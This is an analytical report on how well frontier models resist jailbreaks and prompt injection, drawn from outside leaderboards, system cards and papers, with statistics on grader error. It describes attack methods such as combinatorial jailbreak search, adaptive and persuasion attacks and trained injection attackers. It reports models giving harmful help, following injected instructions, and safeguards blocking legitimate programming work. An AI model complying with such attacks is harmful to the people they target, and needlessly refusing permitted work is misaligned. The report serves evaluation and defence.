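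SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used the same set of biology requests on both models, with safeguards switched on.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards, or it may just have chosen a stricter setting. Telling these apart would require measuring how many harmful requests GPT-5.6 Sol lets through when its filters are strict enough to refuse 4.7% of harmless ones, as Astra's did.

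### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measures

Most outside tests examine one company's models at a time. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared models from four companies under nearly identical conditions (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 combinations on each model. Software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

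The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

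| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average search cost per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of the combinations the expert chose. The costs in the table are for random search, so they would be much lower for a skilled attacker.

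Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two that were weak in other domains. This agrees with the Institute's finding that biology is one of the best-defended domains, but the grading may partly explain the result. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed that it was. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

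The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the graders missed 27% in explosives and random search still found universal jailbreaks there. But the zeros for biology are less certain than those for cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

The graders' miss rate on well-defended models is unknown because the human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 answers, out of 600, that came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

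### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. They start from the expected cost for an attacker who tries combinations one by one until one proves universal:

cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before a success.

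They also increase the effort needed if the successful combinations are near-copies, because it is harder to find any of ten versions of one idea than any of ten separate ideas.

If no combination works, the last term in the formula has no upper limit. The researchers therefore ask how common universal jailbreaks could be if 1,000 random combinations contained none. If more than three in 1,000 were universal, a sample of that size would have had over a 95% chance of including at least one. They conclude with 95% confidence that the share is at most three in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least about 334 combinations on average. Dividing $14,200 by 334 gives about $43 per combination. They calculate that fully testing one combination takes 103 requests, at about 41 cents each.

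This makes the bound reasonable for an attacker who tests every combination fully. A more careful attacker would first try each combination on eight requests and drop the hopeless ones. Eight requests for each of 334 combinations would cost about $1,100 at the same price per request. Timm and colleagues give $14,200 for this attacker too, which seems too high if nearly all combinations fail early.

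The headline claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" also rests on two different measures. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, whereas the $14,200 is a statistical bound on the cost of finding the first one. The researchers' figures allow a fairer comparison between attackers who test every combination fully.

| Model | Estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak, outside biology |
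|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $719 to $954, depending on the domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 |

On this measure, breaking the two strongest models costs at least 15 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5, but possibly only about twice as much as breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro in its best-defended domain outside biology. The ranking stays the same, and the true cost of breaking the strongest models could be far higher than the lower bound.

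All these figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and uses only its building blocks. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which they consider especially effective against well-defended systems but too expensive to run at this scale. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), repeats most of these caveats but overstates one result. It says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, although the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

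### Earlier and later models on the same test

Timm and colleagues also tested an earlier model from three of the four companies. In biology, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. Grok's safeguards seem to have stalled or slipped when the domains are combined, but the separate results show a clear improvement in biology. Whatever the developer, SpaceXAI, did to improve the biology safeguards evidently had little effect in the other domains.

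FAR.AI's test can't show any improvement for Anthropic and OpenAI. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not do better. Yet the Institute's experts broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, although both models have a perfect score on the test. A perfect score therefore means that a model resists combinations of widely known attacks, but an expert may still be able to break it within a working day.

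### Three Claude models compared

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which used a finer scale, did find differences between Anthropic's models. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. All three models faced two types of attack. In adaptive search, an attacking model keeps revising its request based on the answers. In persuasion, it rewords the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

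| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of both types together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success of adaptive search among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success of persuasion among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

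The average number of attempts per success rose from 17 with Opus 4.8 to 37 with Fable 5, then fell to 12 with Fable 5.1. Safety improved considerably and then became worse than it had been with Opus 4.8, so this isn't a plateau.

The overall rates combine opposite trends in different categories. On requests that endanger children, the success rate of adaptive search fell with each model, from 18.6% to 10.2% and then to 5.5%. On requests about crime and fraud, the success rate of persuasion fell from 4.9% to 0.5% and then rose to 15.7%. In cybersecurity, both Fable models were far more robust than Opus 4.8. Anthropic seems to have made lasting progress in some areas while regressing in others, as SpaceXAI did with Grok.

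Franco argues that Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came mostly from answering less often. Among answered attempts, the attack worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. But safeguards are meant to stop models from answering harmful requests, so excluding unanswered attempts leaves out many of the cases in which they worked. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a larger safety margin than those of any previous model. If it then relaxed them for Fable 5.1 to refuse fewer harmless requests, part of the decline came from making the model more useful. The study used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether users benefited.

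Persuasion is harder to explain in this way. Even among answered attempts, it worked more than 13 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. That suggests Fable 5.1 is less robust, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, and that attacker may have been more persuasive. The change of attacker probably isn't the whole explanation, because a stronger attacker should have done better in every category, and this one did worse on requests that endanger children. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether Fable 5.1 is less robust.

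The ranking of the weaker models also depends on how strict the judging is. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule. The least robust was Opus 4.8 when one or two judges were enough, and Fable 5.1 when at least three had to agree. The study also does not model all the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, which would lower attack success rates in practice.

Franco also ran a large set of fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-plays, about 47,000 times each against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Adaptive search succeeded dozens of times more often against the same models, so a developer who tested only against a fixed list would wrongly conclude that almost nothing was left to fix.

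### Is the gap between companies a choice?

FAR.AI concludes from its leaderboard that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. It has therefore proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards and must not reliably help with the most dangerous requests when attacked with any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks. FAR.AI sees the standard as a minimum, since a model that meets it may still be insecure. Failing it means that a model lacks protection its competitors already have.

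The first half of the conclusion is well supported. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have reached a hard limit on resistance to these attacks, because two comparable models resisted all of them. If Grok's and Gemini's safety has levelled off, the cause must be something their developers did or didn't do.

It is less clear whether SpaceXAI and Google chose to have weaker safeguards. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated improvement, starting with Anthropic's filters in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences in July 2025. A company that started later may be at an earlier stage of the same process. FAR.AI has no figures on what any company spent, and the leaderboard doesn't measure over-refusal, so it can't show how much usefulness SpaceXAI or Google would have to give up to catch up. If they would lose little, their weak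 safeguards are hard to defend, but if they would lose a lot, they may have made the same kind of trade-off as the developer in the earlier example who stopped at the third filter setting.

We also can't use the leaderboard to judge whether the leading companies are approaching a limit of their own, because their models have already reached the top of its scale. The only useful evidence comes from tests that still break those models. So far, those tests show large gains in biology, universal jailbreaks found within hours in cybersecurity, and a newer Claude model that was easier to persuade than the one before it.

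## Developers' own results from one model generation to the next

Developers can run the same tests on each of their models before release, with individual safeguards switched on or off. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. But they choose the tests and often change them, so few tests have results for many successive models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a fairly clean comparison over a short period, because Anthropic reran its current tests on several earlier models. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users.

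### Claude models from June to September 2026

The figures below are failure rates. "Model alone" means the model without Anthropic's filters or a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). "On claude.ai" adds the system prompt used in Anthropic's chat service. The prompt injection rows give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a scenario within the stated number of attempts. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, run with Anthropic's standard filters on.

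| Failure | Fable 5 (June) | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help given, model alone | 3.06% | 3.66% | 5.33% |
| Harmful help given, on claude.ai | 0.46% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests refused, model alone | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, on claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Malicious coding requests not refused | 9.3% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Malicious computer tasks not refused | 14.3% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
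| Prompt injection, 1 attempt | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Prompt injection, 10 attempts | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, 15 attempts | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

Resistance to prompt injection improved quickly, and the gains grew. Opus 5 cut the 15-attempt rate by about a quarter, and Fable 5.1 then cut it by almost four-fifths. Most attacks that still succeed involve tasks in which the model operates a computer screen. Fable 5.1 failed only five times in about 7,100 runs, so this benchmark can measure little further progress.

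Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, come from a nearly identical set of attacks and are also well above Fable 5.1's 1.0%. The comparison may be uneven because the other companies' models may have had more or fewer filters than Claude.

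Fable 5.1 itself gave harmful help 1.7 times as often as Fable 5 when it received harmful requests. Most of its decline compared with Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, which it tended to refuse before adding practical details anyway. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, even when they discourage drug use.

On claude.ai, however, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 fail equally often. The system prompt there cut failures by a factor of about 11 for Fable 5.1, compared with seven for Fable 5. It made up for Fable 5.1 being less safe without it, so the claude.ai figures alone would suggest a plateau. Companies that build products on Fable 5.1 without such instructions don't get that protection, though Anthropic's filters still apply.

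Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat easier than its predecessor to persuade with a respectable-sounding reason. This makes it less likely that Franco's similar result came only from using a newer attacking model.

The two rows on malicious tasks look most like a plateau. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both failed to refuse 14.3% of malicious computer tasks, and their results on malicious coding differ by less than half a percentage point. These failure rates are far enough from zero that the tests could still have measured an improvement. A hard limit can't explain the result on computer tasks either, because Opus 5 failed less than half as often.

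Anthropic may have relied on its filters, which these tests leave out, or it may have accepted some risk in return for usefulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 fits the second explanation. Of the models compared there, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with legitimate security work.

Anthropic summarised its results for other releases in words. It said that Fable 5 handled harmful requests similarly to previous models, that Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall, and that Opus 5 behaved in line with Opus 4.8 in long conversations. It called Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 5, though slightly worse on single harmful requests.

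This suggests that progress on harmful requests has been slow. But on claude.ai at least 98.5% of the answers to single harmful requests were already harmless, which leaves little room for improvement. Long conversations leave more room, but Anthropic's tests of them are imprecise. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 on its own behaved appropriately throughout in 58% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 60%, each with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the tests could easily miss a real improvement of ten points.

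### Where the series break

Anthropic warns that even its results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it regularly updates its tests. The table lists the main changes up to September 2026.

| Test | What changed | What remains comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful and harmless requests | Routine updates | Models that Anthropic reran |
| Conversations about influence campaigns | New scenarios, and partial help now counts as a failure | Only results on the new set |
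| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 670 attacks and nine scenarios added, some older models dropped | Models in the September card |
| Prompt injection in coding | Error in the thinking settings corrected, answers from substitute models counted, stronger attacker added | Models tested with the same attacker in the September card |
| Automated attacks on the cyber filters | Two tasks removed, seven added, newer grading model | The four models that Anthropic reran |

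Scores on some tests have reached the maximum. Fable 5.1's filters caught everything in Anthropic's main test for recognising harmful cyber requests, so a later version can't score higher. A test of how well models can run covert influence campaigns also appears to have reached its limit, and Anthropic is developing a harder one. It has already retired CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, for the same reason.

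Combining figures from different cards can be misleading, as the results for prompt injection in coding show. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the June card, adaptive attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 0.41% of attempts. The September card reports 9.70% for the same, unchanged model, which is about 24 times as high.

Most of the increase probably comes from requests to Fable that Anthropic's cyber filter blocks, which the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The September test counted those answers for the first time, and Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the valid answers in the test of Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 2.09% in June, so the attacks or the selection of requests must have changed as well.

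### A stronger attacker in the coding test

Gray Swan then trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions of the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It also tested the models with its prompt injection probes, detectors that check material from outside sources before the model acts on it. The last column divides the rate with probes by the rate without them.

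| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Approximate share of successful attacks that the probes miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |

Tests with the stronger attacker reveal a large improvement in safety from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. With the probes on, an attacker needs almost eight attempts per success against Fable 5.1, compared with three against Fable 5. In tests with the earlier attacker, safety appears to have stalled between the two models.

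This improvement came mostly from letting Fable answer more requests itself. The stronger attacker never succeeded on any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. It succeeded only on requests that went to Opus 4.8, roughly 64% of the total, which implies that Opus 4.8 followed the attacker's instructions about nine times out of ten. The cyber filter, which protects against one kind of misuse, therefore made users more vulnerable to another, a possibility that Wu and colleagues' game rules out. If Anthropic can make the filter block fewer harmless requests, users should also become safer from prompt injection.

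paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, goes too far in writing that every successful break in Anthropic's tests ran on the substitute model. That is true of the coding tests, but not of tests in which the model used a web browser. There, eight of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 did not involve a substitute.

The probes also help some models much more than others. They stop about four-fifths of the attacks that get past Opus 5, but only a fifth of those that get past Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 and the probes seem to miss many of the same attacks, so using the same probes more widely would do little to protect Sonnet 5.

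Even Fable 5.1 with probes failed at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts will usually succeed. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. The browser test used attacks first developed against an older model and allowed ten attempts per scenario. In that test, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards stopped all 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1.

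### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has kept working on one kind of defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. The version that replaced the impractical prototype used about 24% more computing power than an unguarded model and, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break this second version. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

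| Version | Result of attacks | Harmless requests blocked | Added computing | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use | High | Thousands of hours |
| February 2025 | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded; public found one universal jailbreak | 0.38 points more than without filters | About 24% | About 3,700 hours |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | No full universal jailbreak | 0.05% of real traffic | About a fortieth of a comparison design's | Over 1,700 hours |

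The second version matched the prototype's protection with much less computation, and the third cut false refusals by almost 90%. Nothing in these results suggests that further effort had stopped helping, although much of the benefit was fewer false refusals for users and lower computing costs for Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether protection itself rose between the second and third versions, because the public challenge attracted many people of unknown skill, while later tests used different red-teamers and questions. A system that withstands 1,700 hours of testing might also still fail before 3,700.

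Anthropic's filters seem to have blocked more legitimate requests again when the company turned to cybersecurity. The current filters appear to build on the same research, but harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones in this field because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper bound and includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic.

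The drawback of safeguards is clearer in ordinary programming. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic again seems to have kept protection about the same while blocking less legitimate work. The two models were about equally robust to its automated attacker, which gets 400 calls to the model and can return to an earlier point after a refusal. Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, although more than Opus 5.

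Red-teamers under contract to Anthropic had little success against the new filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, four of which led to a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software fault). In each of those four, a weaker AI model had supplied the decisive parts.

Those four cases suggest a limit on what one developer can achieve. Anthropic can refuse to supply the most dangerous part of a task, but it can't stop someone from getting that part from another company's model. It could also block more of the harmless parts, but the more it blocked, the more it would hinder legitimate programmers.

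### The Fable 5 episode

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic judged that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after the release, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* attributes the decision to Amazon's reported discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities.

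Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after the two sides worked on a new filter. According to the same newsletter, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

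Anthropic disputed the separate claim by Pliny the Liberator. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Some of the confusion may arise because users can receive an answer from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, while believing they have broken Fable 5. Anthropic found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material, but such a review can only find misuse that Anthropic recognises.

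The June jailbreak is consistent with Fable 5's good results in outside tests. The government reacted to a single reported weakness. FAR.AI measured how common universal jailbreaks were, and a model can resist all those tested while still having many narrow weaknesses.

They also disagreed about what counts as harm. Anthropic's filters have a safety margin, so a jailbreak can defeat a filter without giving an attacker anything useful. By September, Anthropic had decided to let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocked searches of compiled programs. At least part of what the June jailbreak unlocked may therefore now be permitted. A test that counted that behaviour as a failure in June and as normal use in September would show better results even if the filters were no better at stopping attacks.

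Anthropic's proposed severity scale is an attempt to settle such disputes in advance. It rates a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", scoring stops at level 0. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably have been at level 0. Someone who believed that Fable 5 gave attackers new abilities would rate the jailbreak higher, so the scale would narrow the disagreement but not remove it.

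The first question compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so the jailbreak's rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been rated severe in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would be rated zero today. As other companies' models become more capable, the same jailbreak of Claude is rated less severe, and Anthropic's safety record improves without any defensive effort.

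This is a sensible way to judge how much harm one jailbreak adds. But if every developer used it to decide how much protection was enough, each could point to a competitor's less protected model that already gives the same help, and the least protected model could become the standard for the rest.

### What developers expect, and what they spend

Developers don't promise complete protection. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI can never reach zero but that good choices can make them very small.

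The comparison with scams implies that attackers will keep adapting, and Gray Swan's results with two attackers support this. In the same scenarios, switching to the better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%. But Anthropic's results also show that attack success rates can fall substantially well before the problem is solved, so OpenAI's view doesn't imply that progress will soon stop.

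Developers don't report the spending or staff time behind these results, so the results can't show how much safety improved per unit of effort. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but that fraction is unquantified and covers much more than safeguards against misuse. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before Fable 5's launch, but without the original headcount, we can't tell how many people it added. The fall in successful prompt injections from 6.5% to 1.0% might have taken ten people or several hundred.

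Delaying a release is also a form of defensive effort. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The announcement came three weeks after the release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

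The pause suggests that Anthropic thinks its current filters are inadequate for its next models, even though they do well on many of its tests. A more capable model makes each successful jailbreak more dangerous, so a filter with an unchanged failure rate can become unacceptable. The company also seems to expect more work to improve the filters, since waiting would make little sense if it thought they had reached a hard limit. If Anthropic publishes comparable test results when it resumes releases, outsiders can estimate how much the delay improved protection.

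## How tests can make safety look flat

Comparable results are only useful if the tests can detect an improvement. Some tests in Anthropic's system cards no longer can, because scores have reached the maximum. Tests can also miss progress when scores are far from perfect, or show a trend in safety that doesn't exist.

### Grader error sets a floor

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so an AI model called a grader usually decides which answers are harmful. Graders sometimes flag harmless answers (false alarms) and sometimes pass harmful ones (misses). If θ is the true share of harmful answers, f the share of harmless answers that the grader flags, and m the share of harmful answers that it misses, then

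measured rate = (1 − m)·θ + f·(1 − θ).

Epidemiologists have long used this equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders. The table assumes the grader flags 2% of harmless answers and misses 10% of harmful ones.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
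|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The model becomes 100 times safer between the first row and the third, but the measured rate falls only to about a third of what it was. A graph of the measured rate would show a plateau at 2% that no defensive effort could lower. False alarms cause almost all of this distortion. A grader with the same false alarms but no misses would still show a fall from only 6.9% to 2.0%. A grader with the same misses but no false alarms would show the full hundredfold improvement, from 4.5% to 0.045%.

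Many graders do worse than the one in this example. FAR.AI's panel of three missed almost a quarter of successful jailbreaks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open graders on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. They also had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, and confirmed that people still labelled them the same way.

| Grader | Misses, original answers | Misses, story versions | False alarms, original answers | False alarms, story versions |
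|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so one answer changes it by two points. WildGuard graded the original answers most accurately, but with its error rates on those answers, a fall in the true failure rate from 5% to 0.05% would look like a fall from 16% to 12%. In practice, the lowest possible measured rate is probably below 12%, because many answers in a typical test are short refusals that are easy to grade.

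A developer who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from labelled answers and reporting a confidence interval with the result. The added uncertainty matters little when the true failure rate is 5%, but it is much larger than a rate of 0.05%. If a grader flags 20 of 1,000 answers that people have confirmed are harmless, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. A measured failure rate of 2.04% is then compatible with a true rate of anything from zero to about 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when 1 − m − f is small. For ShieldGemma on the original answers it is 0.4, so the correction multiplies any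 error in the measured rate by 2.5.

### When grader error differs between models

A developer who only wants to compare two models doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate exactly. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the measured difference is 1 − m − f times the true one. With the error rates in the first table, an improvement from 0.5% to 0.05% would appear as a drop of 0.4 percentage points. About 11,000 graded answers from each model would be enough to distinguish that drop from chance.

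However, graders' error rates often differ between the model versions being compared, and writing style alone can cause the difference. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are harmful, and that a new version is just as harmful but writes more like a storyteller. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found, the share of answers the HarmBench grader marks as harmful would fall from 35% to 24%, and the developer would get credit for improving safety when only the style had changed.

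Changes in style can also hide an improvement. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a safeguard for models that take spoken input, includes a human check of 500 graded answers. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless answers (14%) and missed three of the 186 harmful ones (2%). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger. *SARSteer* concludes that its results, if anything, understate the improvement, which follows if the false-alarm rate is the same with and without the safeguard. But if a developer teaches a model to explain its refusals, false alarms may rise while real failures fall, and the two changes could cancel out.

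Graders can miss unsafe answers most often where a model is weakest. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven graders on 35,508 answers to altered questions, most of them disguised in some way. For the two kinds of disguise that drew the highest rates of unsafe answers, the graders caught between 0.7% and 14% of those answers on one and between 1% and 26% on the other. Anyone relying on these graders could easily mistake the most effective disguises for the least effective.

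For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four open models had given under five types of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four graders did little better than chance. Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One grader was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that all the others had misjudged.

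Graders are probably better than this in everyday use. The people in this study labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals and left the difficult cases. But whether an attack counts as a success often depends on those cases. Judging by the study's counts, about 78% of the flagged answers were harmless, although its text gives that figure as the percentage that were harmful.

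### Many attempts set a ceiling

Some tests allow several tries at each request and count the model as having failed if any try succeeds. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Tries per request | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% | 4.9% |
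| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |

If an attacker gets 1,000 tries per request, cutting the success rate per try (p) from 5% to 0.5% makes almost no visible difference, because the attacker still nearly always succeeds. The next cut, to 0.05%, looks like a sudden breakthrough. With one try per request, the first cut is easy to see, but the second takes thousands of requests to confirm. Comparisons are clearest when the number of tries is roughly 1/p, so the best number rises as safeguards improve. Testers can avoid guessing this number by reporting results for several numbers of tries, as Anthropic does for prompt injection.

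Real attempts are rarely independent, and some requests are much harder to protect against than others. A success rate of 5% per attempt could mean that every request works one time in 20, or that 5% of requests always work and the rest never do. A test that tries each request once would measure about 5% in both cases, but after 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker would have succeeded on practically every request in the first case and on only 5% of them in the second.

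Anthropic's coding test shows both problems. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If that had been the chance in every scenario, 200 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but four were never broken. The other 36 count as broken whether an attack worked once or 100 times, so halving the success rate in each might hardly change the number of broken scenarios.

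More attempts also mean more grader errors. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 tries per request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag about ten in 10,000, so the test will record a success on almost every request, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison, this attack seemed the most successful, but after a correction for false alarms it was the least successful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

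### Failures too rare to count

As safeguards improve, more tests end with no failures at all. Suppose a system passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

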